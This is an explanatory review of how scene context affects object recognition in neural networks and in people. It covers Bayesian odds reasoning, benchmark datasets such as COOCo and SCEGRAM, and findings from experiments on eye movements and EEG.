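# Do neural networks use scene context the way human vision does?

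## What is scene context, and how can its use be measured?

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* by Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) is a collection of images for testing artificial vision systems. It includes a photograph of a laptop on an office desk and an edited copy in which a large piece of ham replaces the laptop. The office helps a viewer recognize the laptop, because people expect laptops in offices, but it is misleading when the object is ham, which the viewer can identify only by its own appearance.

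Psychologists have studied this influence of surroundings on recognition since the early 1970s. Neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from large numbers of example images, also learn which objects tend to appear in which surroundings. Do networks use a scene the way people do, and would using it better make them more robust, that is, more reliable on images unlike those in their training data?

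### The parts of a scene

Scene context is everything in an image other than the object that the viewer has to recognise. Its coarsest part is the type of place, such as a kitchen or a street. Wu, Wick and Pomplun (2014), in *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes*, call this the gist of a scene, which a viewer extracts in the first 20 to 100 milliseconds. Context also includes the layout of surfaces and spaces, and the other objects. A table makes a chair likely and helps predict its position and pose, since chairs usually face tables, just as keyboards sit below monitors. Oliva and Torralba give these last examples in *The role of context in object recognition*, and add that such relations differ in strength, since a plate is usually on a table but may be on a shelf, whereas a fire hydrant is always on the ground.

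Some objects carry more of this information than others. In *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects*, Draschkow and Võ (2017) proposed that large, fixed objects such as desks, beds and stoves act as anchors that people use to predict where the computer, pillow or pot will be.

An object is congruent with its scene if it fits there and incongruent if it does not. An object can be incongruent in two ways. It is a semantic violation if it is of a kind that does not belong in the scene, such as a printer on a stove. It is a syntactic violation if it belongs in the scene but is in a wrong or impossible position, such as a bar of soap floating above a sink. *SCEGRAM* (Öhlschläger and Võ, 2016) presents photographs of 62 indoor scenes with both kinds of violation and their combinations. In one bathroom, toilet paper on its holder is congruent, while a cup on the holder is a semantic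 violation. Toilet paper on the toilet lid is a mild syntactic violation, and toilet paper in mid-air is an extreme one. A cup in mid-air is both a semantic and a syntactic violation.

Researchers have disagreed about which violations are semantic and which are syntactic. In 1982, Biederman and colleagues sorted object–scene relations into five types. They counted a hydrant on a mailbox as a semantic violation, because a viewer has to know what a hydrant is to see that it is out of place, and they limited syntax to violations of physics. Võ and Wolfe reclassified wrong positions as syntactic in 2013, and Öhlschläger and Võ follow them. A toothbrush lying in the sink is therefore a semantic violation in Biederman's scheme but a syntactic one in Võ and Wolfe's, which matters when comparing results across decades.

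### Weighing the object against the scene

Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, set out the mathematics of combining the two sources of information. They divide the measurements of an image into local ones, from the region of the object, and contextual ones, from the rest. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

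P(object | local, context) = [P(local | object, context) ÷ P(local | context)] × P(object | context)

The last factor is the contextual prior: what the scene alone says about which objects are likely. The fraction before it holds the object evidence, or what the object's own pixels say about its identity. When there are two candidates to compare, the denominator is the same for both and cancels, which leaves a simpler rule:

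posterior odds = object evidence ratio × contextual prior odds

Suppose a photograph of a bathroom contains an object with a grip and a nozzle that can only be a hair dryer or a drill. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the bathroom favours "hair dryer" by 20 to 1. The object is really a drill, but the picture is blurred and the pixels favour "drill" by only 2 to 1. Dividing 20 by 2 leaves odds of 10 to 1 for the hair dryer, so the answer is wrong. In a clear picture, the pixels favour "drill" by 1,000 to 1. The bathroom cuts that to 50 to 1, so the answer is right. The two answers tie when the pixels favour "drill" by 20 to 1.

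The rule is still sound even though it gets the blurred drill wrong. If the prior of 20 to 1 is accurate, ten of every eleven such blurs in bathrooms are hair dryers, and anyone who ignored the room would get those ten wrong. The rule becomes unreliable when the prior is inaccurate. A system that had learned a prior of 5,000 to 1, from pictures in which bathrooms hardly ever contained drills, would label even the clear drill a hair dryer, at odds of 5 to 1. Giving the scene more weight than its reliability warrants is called context bias.

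The short rule usually comes with a simplification. Torralba's *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency* treats an object's appearance as independent of its scene once its kind, size and viewpoint are specified. Without those details the assumption is less reliable, because lighting changes from place to place, and a driver on a motorway mostly sees cars from behind. Torralba splits the prior into three factors: which kinds of object are likely, where in the image they are likely to be, and what size and shape they are likely to have there. He estimated all three from 60 numbers that summarise the whole image, without identifying any objects. From that summary alone, his model correctly predicted the presence or absence of people, furniture, vehicles and trees in 81% of test scenes.

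Torralba's model keeps prior and evidence in separate terms, so researchers can read off the weight of each. Ordinary neural networks and people have no such terms, so researchers have to infer the scene's influence from how recognition changes when they alter the image.

### Four ways to test for context

The most direct way to measure the use of scene context is to keep the object, change its surroundings and compare the scores. Öhlschläger and Võ paired their scenes so that the same cup appears in a kitchen and in a bathroom. Without the pairing, a difference in scores between the cup and toilet paper might mean only that cups are easier to recognise. COOCo keeps the scene fixed and changes the object, so a lower score for the ham than for the laptop could partly reflect that ham is hard to name.

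*Stranger Things* (2026) swaps only the neighbouring objects. Each of its 5,523 computer-generated scenes contains a main object and up to five other objects, which are either all typical of it or all atypical. Automatic detectors then search the images for anything the researchers did not ask for, since even one typical object could add fitting context to a scene that should have none.

Editing is the weak point of such tests, because a pasted object may have false shadows or edges, and a viewer or a network may react to those instead of the mismatch. Öhlschläger and Võ avoided most of these flaws by hanging real objects from a transparent cord. Merlo and colleagues did edit their photographs, but they included a control in which they replaced the original laptop with another laptop. A swap can also change more than one thing at a time. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene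 segmentation*, the incongruent objects were both the wrong kind for the scene and in positions that its structure did not predict, so the comparison cannot separate semantics from syntax.

Researchers can also remove or scramble the scene. If recognition gets worse without the surroundings, something in them was helping, and removing only part of them shows what. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) tests recognition with minimal context, with blurred context and with only the scene's low-level texture. If texture alone helped as much as the intact scene, layout and other objects would have contributed little. Scrambling cuts the scene up and rearranges the pieces, which destroys the layout but keeps the colours and many of the objects. According to *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes*, the earliest experiments compared coherent scenes with scrambled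 ones, and later studies compared fitting scenes with unfitting ones. Scrambling and swapping scenes test different things, because a scrambled kitchen gives less information than a whole one, while an intact bathroom around a toaster gives plenty of information that is misleading.

Showing the scene without the object isolates the contextual prior. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained some networks on backgrounds alone and others on objects alone, and compared them with people under the same conditions. Any score above chance on the backgrounds shows that they contain information about the missing object, but not that an ordinary network uses this information when the object is visible. A network trained only on backgrounds may learn to use clues that an ordinary network would not. The gap where the object was can also reveal its size and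 position.

The remaining test is to degrade the object with blur, noise, a covering or an awkward camera angle. Blur pushes the object evidence towards 1 to 1 and leaves the prior unchanged, so the odds rule predicts that the scene should matter more as the object gets harder to see. Torralba and Sinha show a blurred street in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian, although the two blobs are the same shape, with one turned by 90 degrees. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* reports the predicted pattern in people shown sharp photographs of objects taken from angles that make them hard to recognise. For networks, Merlo and colleagues combine this test with removing the scene by putting random noise over the object, over everything else or over the whole image.

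### Why a neutral baseline matters

Compared with a neutral background, a fitting scene may improve recognition (facilitation) and an unfitting scene may worsen it (interference). Comparing recognition only between fitting and unfitting scenes measures the sum of these two effects, not each one separately.

Suppose a viewer names 90% of objects correctly in fitting scenes and 70% in unfitting ones (invented numbers again). If the score on a neutral background is 70%, the whole difference is facilitation. If it is 90%, the difference is all interference, and at 80% each accounts for half. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) measures the effect in networks with an index that divides the difference between the two accuracies by their sum. The index is 0.125 in all three cases, so it can't separate facilitation from interference. The typicality gap, a model's score on objects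 among usual companions minus its score on objects among unusual ones, can't separate them either, although scenes in which the object has no companions can supply the missing baseline.

In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) showed participants an object for a tenth of a second, then asked them to report its state, such as how far open a laptop was. The first experiment compared only fitting and unfitting scenes, so it could not show whether fitting scenes helped, unfitting scenes hurt, or both. The next two experiments added a control scene, made by overlaying the fitting and unfitting photographs at half strength. Compared with this control, unfitting scenes made reports less precise, and fitting scenes produced no measurable improvement.

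No background is perfectly neutral, though. On a blank background, the viewer doesn't have to separate the object from clutter, which raises baseline performance and can hide real facilitation. A background blended from two photographs keeps the clutter, but half of the blend still fits the object. Few of a network's training photographs show an object on flat grey or surrounded by noise, so the network may do badly on such a baseline just because the image is unfamiliar.

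### The kinds of network

Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. Most are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image in many layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's results, so later layers cover large regions that mix object and background. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, from the first layer on, updates its description of each patch with information from all the others. With either design, a single label can make a scene swap hard to interpret, because "desk" is the wrong label for the ham but a fair description of the picture.

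Object detectors avoid that ambiguity because they output a box and a label for every object they find. Older detectors slid a window across the image and judged each window separately, so their design excluded most of the context. *Using the Forest* describes how to add a summary of the whole scene to a detector. Current detectors generally process the full image before placing any boxes.

Vision-language models learn from images and text together. Some, such as CLIP, match pictures to captions. Others, such as LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, answer questions about an image in words. Merlo and colleagues give these models the coordinates of a box and ask for the name of the object inside it. Open-ended answers also allow object hallucination, an error in which a model reports an object that is not in the image.

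### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

If nearly every laptop in a training set stands on a desk, a network can score well by treating desks as evidence of laptops. The usual framing of this problem comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), where a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Whether the desk is a shortcut depends on the images the network sees later. Desks would still help it recognize laptops in other offices, but would mislead it in a shop that sells empty desks.

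An out-of-distribution input comes from different conditions than the training data. The term covers situations that require opposite behavior from a system, and the bathroom example contains three of them.

A clear drill in a bathroom is a familiar object in an unusual scene. The object evidence is strong and the prior from the scene is wrong, so a system can rely less on the room without losing accuracy. A blurred hair dryer in the same bathroom is a degraded object in a familiar scene. Its pixels might favour "drill" by 2 to 1, in which case the system needs the room to identify it correctly. A blurred drill in the bathroom combines a degraded object with an unusual scene. The room favours the wrong answer, but a system that ignored it would have only 2-to-1 evidence for "drill". COOCo includes all three kinds of case: a clearly visible ham on an office desk, a laptop obscured by noise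 in an office, and the ham on the desk obscured by noise.

Training a network to ignore backgrounds would therefore help it recognize the clear drill but make it worse at recognizing the blurred hair dryer. The network's overall robustness score would depend on how many images of each kind the test included.

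## Does a fitting scene help people recognise an object?

People name a briefly glimpsed object more accurately when it fits its scene. Psychologists have found this repeatedly since the 1970s, but they disagree about whether the scene changes what people see or only what they guess.

In one of the early experiments, in 1975, Stephen Palmer briefly showed people drawings of single objects and asked them to identify each one. Before the object appeared, people saw a drawing of a scene it fitted, a scene it didn't fit, or no scene. Compared with seeing no scene, people were more accurate after a fitting scene and less accurate after an unfitting one. Davenport (2005) notes in *Context in Object and Scene Perception* that each scene stayed on the screen for two seconds before the object appeared. That gave people time to think of likely objects in advance, which they don't usually do before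 looking at something.

### Biederman's five relations

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, put the object inside the scene. They proposed that five relations distinguish a coherent scene from a display of unrelated objects: support, interposition (an object hides what is behind it), probability, position and size. They made 247 scenes by laying clear sheets with drawings of 42 objects over 17 background drawings, so that they could break one or more of these relations at a time.

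Ninety-six students saw every scene. On each trial, a student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for them to shift their gaze. A mask made of tangled lines then replaced the scene, and a dot showed where one of the objects had been. The student had to say whether that object was the one named, which it was on half the trials.

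A "yes" is a hit if the named object was at the dot and a false alarm if it was not. Someone who always answers "yes" scores 100% on hits, so the hit rate alone does not measure how well people see. Biederman and colleagues therefore also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The value of d′ is 0 if people say "yes" equally often whether or not the object is there, and it rises as they get better at telling the difference.

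The students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal relations to their scenes and 45.0% of those that broke at least one relation. Sensitivity fell from 1.62 with no violation to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. The next figures show the effect of each violation on its own, corrected for differences between the objects and for their size, camouflage and distance from the centre of gaze.

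| Relation broken | Example | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Interposition | The building behind shows through the hydrant | 1.77 |
| Probability | A hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | A hydrant floating in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| Size | A hydrant larger than a building | 0.61 |

In Biederman and colleagues' experiments, letting the background show through an object (an interposition violation) did not make it harder to recognise. Putting an object in the wrong kind of scene did less harm than putting it in the wrong position or drawing it at the wrong size. Later researchers have mostly studied the wrong kind of scene, so experiments that change only the type of scene may underestimate how much people rely on its layout. The comparison is rough because the violations were chosen to be about equally obvious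 to raters who, unlike the participants, could look for as long as they liked.

The ranking also contradicted a common theory of the time, in which viewers first work out surfaces and depth, then identify the objects, and only then judge whether they belong together. On that theory, a floating hydrant should be more disruptive than one on a mailbox, because a viewer can see that something is floating without knowing what it is. But the students found the hydrant on the mailbox harder to detect. In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would be, and had to say whether anything was wrong with it. They caught 88% of the violations from the same 150-millisecond glimpse, with a false-alarm rate of 10.3%.

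Biederman and colleagues also tested how well students detected a normal object, such as a hydrant on the pavement, when the scene contained an odd one, such as a sofa floating above the street. The students detected the normal objects as well as they did in scenes with nothing odd. A single odd object therefore does not stop people from understanding the scene, and only the odd object becomes harder to detect. Scrambling a whole scene does make normal objects harder to identify, possibly because it puts most of the other objects out of place.

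### Photographs shown for 80 milliseconds

Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter replaced the drawings with colour photographs in a 2004 study, which Davenport reprints in her thesis. They pasted one prominent object into each of 28 photographs, then swapped the objects between pairs of scenes, for example putting a zebra in a living room and a sofa on the African plains. Twelve people saw each scene once, for 80 milliseconds followed by a mask, and typed the name of the object. They named 82% of the objects correctly when the scene fitted and 68% when it didn't.

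Each person saw 14 scenes of each kind, so the difference was about two objects per person. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant across people and across pictures. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?*, from 2015, replicated the difference with another naming task.

An unfitting object, such as a zebra in a living room, also seems to make the scene harder to recognise. Another twelve people named the scene instead of the object, and were right about 70% of scenes with a fitting object and 54% of scenes with an unfitting one. A further group, who had to name both, named the objects about as well as people who named only objects, but did worse on the scenes.

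These photographs changed the whole background at once, but other experiments have tested the background, the other objects and their arrangement separately. Davenport (2007) put two objects in the foreground and found that people named them more accurately if they came from the same setting, whether or not they fitted the background. Boyce, Pollatsek and Rayner (1989) found that a fitting background also helps, regardless of the other objects in it. In *Spatial context in recognition*, Bar and Ullman (1996) found that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their proper positions relative to each other.

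### Seeing or guessing?

Someone who glimpses a pale shape on a farm may type "pig" because the farm helped them see a pig, or because a pig seemed a good guess. Response bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of what is in the picture, can therefore look like better vision.

A viewer glimpses pictures of kitchens and says whether each contains a frying pan or, on other trials, a fire hydrant. For either object, the viewer sees well enough to be certain on 40 of every 100 trials and guesses on the other 60. Frying pans are plausible in kitchens and hydrants are not, so the viewer guesses "yes" on 40 of the 60 uncertain trials for pans but only 20 of the 60 for hydrants.

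| Object in question | Hits | False alarms | d′ with its own false alarms | d′ with averaged false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Fire hydrant | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The viewer sees both objects equally well, and d′ is the same for both when each hit rate is paired with its own false-alarm rate. If a researcher instead uses the average false-alarm rate, 30%, for both objects, the frying pan seems much easier to see.

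Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, argued that this kind of averaging had produced the 1982 result. Biederman and colleagues had rejected guessing as an explanation because, they reasoned, if students said "no" whenever the object at the dot looked out of place, violations should have reduced false alarms, but false alarms rose slightly. That argument covers only bias from the object in the picture, and the name can also bias answers. When the scene was a kitchen, students were more likely to say "yes" wrongly to "frying pan" than to "truck". Biederman and colleagues reported this difference and accepted that it might come from guessing, but, as Davenport explains, their d′ averaged over it.

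Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment. They found the same advantage for fitting objects when they averaged false alarms across fitting and unfitting names, but the advantage disappeared when they used a separate rate for each. They then changed the task so that people saw the scene and then chose between two answers that either both fitted it or both did not, so knowing that the scene was a kitchen no longer favoured either answer. One of these experiments showed no effect of the scene, and another showed an advantage for unfitting objects.

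In a 1999 follow-up, *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, Hollingworth and Henderson asked people to choose between two objects of the same type. People were no better at this when the object fitted its scene. The researchers concluded that the visual system identifies objects without using knowledge of where they usually occur.

Davenport objected to the design of these experiments. The question was always about the odd object in an unfitting scene, but it could be about any of several objects in a fitting scene, so people could do better by looking for whatever was out of place. She also argued that showing the same objects and scenes many times may have weakened the effect. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the students in 1982 saw the same 42 objects repeatedly and still missed more of the odd ones.

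Free naming avoids some of the bias, since nobody suggests an answer. If people had typed whatever usually belongs in the scene, they would often have answered "sofa" for the zebra in the living room. Davenport and Potter found one such error in 168 trials. This rules out blind guessing, but not guessing from partial evidence, as when someone glimpses a white blob in an Arctic scene and infers that it is an igloo.

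Davenport showed the object and the scene separately to test whether people use the scene to work out afterwards what the object was. Sixteen people saw an object on a mottled background for 80 milliseconds and a scene for 80 milliseconds, half a second apart and in either order. They could still have reasoned from the scene, but their accuracy was almost the same with fitting scenes (64%) and unfitting ones (63%). When another sixteen people saw the objects inside the scenes, accuracy was 65% with fitting scenes and 57% with unfitting ones. She took this as evidence that the scene acts during perception, not in later reasoning. The evidence is weak, because the second group also saw a picture of plain mottled colours on each trial, and fitting scenes helped only when the scene came before that picture, which her explanation does not predict.

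*Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* (2020) reports experiments in which people saw an object and a scene at the same time but as separate pictures, for example side by side. People still categorised them better when they matched. A scene can therefore influence the answer even when the object isn't in it, but people could have guessed from a separate picture just as they could from a background.

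*Objects sharpen visual scene representations* (Brandman and Peelen, 2023) cites earlier studies in which a scene made blurry objects look sharper. This is better evidence that the scene affects perception, because guessing an object's name would not obviously make it look sharper.

The odds rule also limits what the forced-choice experiments can prove. If both answers are equally plausible in the scene, the contextual prior is 1 to 1, and the rule predicts no benefit from the scene even for someone whose perception uses the scene perfectly. Comparing false-alarm rates does not solve this problem, because a prior that acts during perception could raise hits and false alarms together, just as guessing does. Hollingworth and Henderson's results therefore suggest that a fitting scene does not improve the object evidence, but they do not show that people recognise objects without using the scene.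 Davenport similarly notes that theories of guessing and of unconscious inference both predict that people will favour the likely answer, but differ over whether this happens during perception or after it.

### When people notice the odd object more

Spaak, Peelen and de Lange (2022), in *Scene context impairs perception of semantically congruent objects*, found that people perceived objects better when the objects did not fit the scene. They had expected this result based on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and responds most strongly where the prediction is wrong. A cup in a dishwasher is predictable, so it should get less processing than a cup on a toilet-roll holder.

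An online study tested 300 people with photographs from SCEGRAM. In one experiment, 100 people saw a scene with an object in it for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen for a tenth of a second, then the scene without the object. This sequence repeated until they noticed what was changing, up to 13 times. They noticed the change faster when the object did not fit the scene.

Faster responses might only mean that people were more willing to press the key, so the other 200 people took an accuracy test. They looked at a scene for 2.5 seconds and, half a second later, chose which of two similar objects of the same type, such as two cups, had been in it. They were less accurate when the object fitted the scene.

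Spaak and colleagues also dealt with the problem that Davenport had found in the earlier forced-choice experiments. On some trials, they asked about an ordinary object instead of the odd one. The chance of being asked about the odd object ranged from 17% to 83% across groups. The advantage for odd objects persisted even when looking out for them was a bad strategy, and its size was related to separate ratings of how well the objects fitted their scenes.

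Much of the apparent conflict with Davenport and Potter comes from differences between the tasks. A kitchen helps a viewer decide that a white shape is a cup, but not which of two cups it is. Viewing time also differs. People get a single glimpse in 80 milliseconds, but in 2.5 seconds they can look at several things and spend longer on whatever seems strange. They may still recognise the cup in the dishwasher as a cup but take in fewer of its details. The half-second delay before the question also means that the test partly measures memory. "Impairs perception" is therefore a broad description of a result about noticing changes and telling similar objects apart.

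Spaak and colleagues themselves expect a fitting scene to help when it is relevant to the task, or when the picture is brief or degraded. For example, they say people will more readily identify an oval blob as a computer mouse if it is next to something shaped like a keyboard. Biederman and colleagues suggested a similar way to reconcile the findings in 1982, writing that odd objects are hard to perceive at first but interesting once perceived. On this view, someone could fail to identify a toaster in a bathroom at a glance, yet remember it better than the toothbrush after a longer look. The advantage that Hollingworth and Henderson found for unfitting objects is harder to explain this way, because their scenes appeared only briefly.

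### When context matters most

The experiments support the odds rule's prediction about hard-to-see objects better for some kinds of difficulty than for others.

The prediction fits the evidence that a scene can make a blurred object look sharper, the evidence on awkward viewpoints from *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?*, and the effects at 80 and 150 milliseconds. But the experiments with longer exposures also used different tasks, so they do not show how the benefit changes with time alone. Klatsky, Teitelbaum and two colleagues came closer to finding the limit in a 1980 experiment that Biederman and colleagues describe. When people knew in advance where to look, they detected objects with 90% accuracy from a 100-millisecond glimpse. Violations made an object harder to detect even when people were looking straight at it.

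It is less clear whether context matters more for small objects. In a 1982 study, students missed small objects and those far from the centre of gaze more often than large, central ones. But they also missed more objects of any size when the objects did not fit the scene, even directly in front of their eyes. Context therefore matters even for objects that are easy to see, at least in a brief glimpse.

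The idea that a fitting scene helps people recognise occluded objects, which are partly covered by something else, has the least direct support. Davenport expects context to help people recognise occluded and distant objects in everyday life, but her photographs showed prominent objects in the foreground. Biederman and colleagues measured a related factor, how much neighbouring lines camouflaged an object, and found that camouflage made objects only slightly harder to detect.

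People also seem unable to ignore the scene. Davenport and Potter's participants didn't have to attend to the background when they only had to name the object, and the students in 1982 might have done better by ignoring the scene, but it affected both groups. *The influence of scene context on object recognition is independent of attentional focus* (2013) found the same advantage for fitting scenes whether people attended to the object or to the background.

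### Help from a fitting scene or harm from an unfitting one?

Few of these experiments included a neutral baseline. Palmer's did, and his results suggest that a fitting scene is better than no scene. The 1980 experiment by Klatsky and colleagues also included objects with no background. In it, violations made detection worse, and normal scenes made it slightly better as long as the object was not camouflaged.

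Davenport and Potter found that people named objects more accurately on a white background (91%) than in fitting scenes (82%). The researchers suggest that the isolated objects benefited from their clear outlines. Markov and Võ used blended control scenes, which give objects no such advantage, and also found no measurable help from fitting scenes. But their participants reported an object's state, which a fitting room does little to predict.

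Backgrounds can also impair memory. In *Sometimes it helps to be taken out of context*, Evans and Wolfe had people memorise 100 objects in twelve experiments. Irrelevant backgrounds made people substantially worse at recognising the objects later.

*Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency* (2025) describes faster and more accurate recognition in fitting scenes as well established. That is fair when fitting scenes are compared with unfitting ones and people have to say what an object is after a brief look. It is much less certain that people recognise objects better in a fitting scene than against a neutral background. Psychologists also still dispute how much of the difference between fitting and unfitting scenes arises in perception and how much in choosing an answer.

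## How do people's eyes and brains respond to an object that does not belong?

Naming and detection tests record only a viewer's final answer. Eye trackers and brain recordings also show what happens before it, and they reveal a response to incongruent objects even when people score equally well with congruent and incongruent ones.

People see fine detail only with the fovea, the centre of the retina, which covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, or roughly the width of two little fingers at arm's length. They therefore move their eyes about three times a second, pausing on one spot between movements in what is called a fixation. An incongruent object might attract the eye while it is still in peripheral vision, or it might only hold the eye once someone happens to look at it. Attraction would be more surprising, because viewers would have to work out from blurry peripheral vision roughly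 what the object is and that it doesn't belong.

### Attracting the eye

In 1978, Loftus and Mackworth showed people line drawings of scenes, such as a farmyard containing either a tractor or an octopus. People looked at the octopus earlier, more often and for longer than at the tractor. Eye movements to these objects covered more than 7 degrees on average, which suggested that viewers had detected the mismatch from well outside the fovea, within their first fixation on the picture.

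Võ and Henderson (2009), in *Does gravity matter?*, found no such attraction. They made 20 realistic computer-generated scenes, such as a kitchen with either a pot (a congruent object) or a printer (a semantic violation) on the stove, and matched the objects for size, position and visual conspicuousness. Twenty-four people studied each scene for 15 seconds for a memory test. Their first eye movement landed on 7% of the semantic violations and 12% of the congruent objects, not a significant difference, and they needed about 11 fixations to reach either. Another 24 people, who had to find a named object as quickly as possible, also reached semantic violations no sooner than congruent objects. Võ and Henderson suggest that the 1978 drawings contained so few objects and so much empty space that an octopus was easy to pick out.

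Later results fall between these. For *Fixation-related Brain Potentials during Semantic Integration of Object–Scene Information*, Coco, Nuthmann and Dimigen photographed real objects in rooms, such as toothpaste (congruent) or a flashlight (incongruent) in a bathroom. Twenty-four people studied 192 photographs and then said whether anything had changed. As in Võ and Henderson's experiments, the first eye movement did not go to incongruent objects significantly more often than to congruent ones. But people first reached an incongruent object after about 5 fixations on average, compared with nearly 7 for a congruent one, and about a quarter of a second sooner. Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference in *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, where 20 people looked freely at photographs from SCEGRAM and reached incongruent objects after 5.0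 fixations and congruent ones after 6.0.

There is therefore little evidence beyond the 1978 drawings that out-of-place objects attract the eye immediately, but better evidence that they attract it modestly later in viewing. Võ and Henderson may have failed to find this later effect in 2009 partly because they had less data. Their first experiment had about 480 trials, while Coco and colleagues analysed 3,318, enough to detect a much smaller difference. Object size may also matter. In their review *The Changing Landscape*, Williams and Castelhano (2019) link it to the mixed results, since viewers have trouble identifying small objects in peripheral vision.

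It seems unlikely that people look at odd objects sooner only because their eyes happen to land near them. In Coco and colleagues' data, the fixation before the first look at the object was on average more than 6 degrees from its nearest edge, too far for the fovea to have taken it in, although the distance varied widely.

### Holding the eye

Researchers largely agree that people look longer at an incongruent object. Võ and Henderson's participants looked at incongruent objects for 798 milliseconds before first looking away, compared with 586 for congruent ones. They looked at floating objects for 806 milliseconds, compared with 577 for objects resting on a surface. When an object was floating, whether it also belonged in the room made no difference to how long they looked.

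The extra time builds up differently for the two kinds of violation. When an object floated, even the first fixation on it was longer, at 305 milliseconds instead of 268. When an object was the wrong kind for the scene, the first fixation was hardly affected, but people made more fixations before moving on. Coco and colleagues also found first fixations of almost equal length (263 and 262 milliseconds), but people spent 519 milliseconds on incongruent objects before looking away, compared with 409 on congruent ones.

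Many researchers treat how long the first fixation on an object lasts as the measure closest to the time needed to identify it. If they are right, people identify a printer on a stove about as quickly as a pot and then look at the printer again. This fits Hollingworth and Henderson's view that the scene does not change how the visual system identifies objects, but the support is weak because people had usually been looking at the scene for a second or more and might have begun identifying the object before their eyes reached it.

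### Are odd objects more informative?

One explanation for the extra looks is that incongruent objects are more informative. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, gives this idea an exact form:

information in bits = −log₂ P(object | scene)

The probability here is the contextual prior, which is how likely an object is to appear in a given scene. In an invented example, one in 4 bathroom sinks has a hairbrush on it and one in 256 has a shoe. Seeing the hairbrush then provides 2 bits of information, and seeing the shoe provides 8.

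Psychologists have often meant something looser, that an odd object adds meaning to the scene, and Pedziwiatr and colleagues tested this version. They cut photographs into overlapping circular patches, showed each patch beside the whole scene, and asked people online to rate how meaningful the patch was from 1 to 6. If people look at the shoe because it is more meaningful, its patch should get a higher rating than the hairbrush's.

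The ratings predicted fairly well where people looked, but not their extra fixations on incongruent objects. In a second experiment, with 122 raters and carefully chosen patches, incongruent objects scored slightly lower than congruent ones, by 0.21 points. This may be because the instructions defined "meaningful" as "informative or recognizable". A shoe on a sink can be informative but hard to recognise, and raters had to combine both judgements in one number. Some raters, however, gave incongruent objects the higher scores. Pedziwiatr and colleagues also think it plausible that raters who believed they were looking at crime scenes would find the odd objects especially meaningful.

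These results count against the idea that incongruent objects attract the eye by being more meaningful, at least as this task measures meaning. They do not test the mathematical version of that idea, because nobody rated how probable the objects were. The main alternative is that incongruent objects hold the eye because they are harder to process and so take more time. This difficulty could also explain why they attract the eye, if people look towards whatever they can't make out from a distance.

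*Exploring the Semantic-Inconsistency Effect in Scenes Using a Continuous Measure* (Damiano, Leemans and Wagemans, 2024) reports results that don't easily fit either explanation. The study placed objects on a continuous scale, using the similarity in meaning between words, whereas most experiments compare objects that clearly fit with objects that clearly don't. Both very expected and very unexpected objects drew more fixations than objects that fitted moderately well. If improbability alone guided the eyes, the most expected objects should have drawn the fewest fixations.

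People may look at highly expected objects for another reason, for example because a stove confirms that the room is a kitchen. The finding complicates experiments with only two categories. If the congruent object is highly typical, it may draw almost as many looks as the odd object, and the experiment will show little difference. Word similarity is an indirect measure, though, since two words can be close in meaning even if the things they name seldom appear together.

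### What brain waves show about timing

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single picture is hard to see among other activity, so researchers present many pictures, line up the recordings at the moment each picture appears, and average them. Unrelated activity is positive on some trials and negative on others, so most of it cancels out. Averaging *n* trials divides it by about √*n*, so 64 trials reduce it to about an eighth. The pattern that remains is called an event-related potential.

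Researchers name parts of this pattern by their direction and approximate timing. The N400 is a negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after the event, and the P600 is a positive voltage at about 600 milliseconds. Both are best known from language research, where a word that makes no sense in its sentence produces a larger N400 and a grammatical error produces a P600.

Ganis and Kutas (2003) applied the method to scenes. They showed a scene, then added an object at a place they had pointed out in advance. Objects that did not fit the scene produced a larger negative response than objects that did. Later researchers found the same response to objects edited into photographs and to real objects photographed in place. The response typically begins 200 to 250 milliseconds after the picture appears and is strongest towards the front and centre of the head, further forward than the N400 for words.

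Võ and Wolfe (2013) found that semantic violations increased the negative response in both an early period (the N300) and a later one (the N400). Mild syntactic violations, in which an object was in a wrong but possible place, produced a P600 instead. Floating objects affected the N300 but did not produce a P600. The common summary that semantic violations produce an N300/N400 and syntactic ones a P600 is therefore accurate only when the syntactic violations are mild.

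The two kinds of violation also have opposite effects on how long a picture seems to last. In Tachmatzidou and Vatakis (2023), *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception*, 25 people saw a normal scene several times, for half a second each time, with an altered version among the repetitions. They judged whether the altered version lasted longer or shorter. Scenes with a floating object seemed to last longer than they did, and scenes with a semantic violation seemed shorter. This is further evidence that people process the two violations differently, but the experiment used only three scenes, and one of them accounted for much of the semantic effect.

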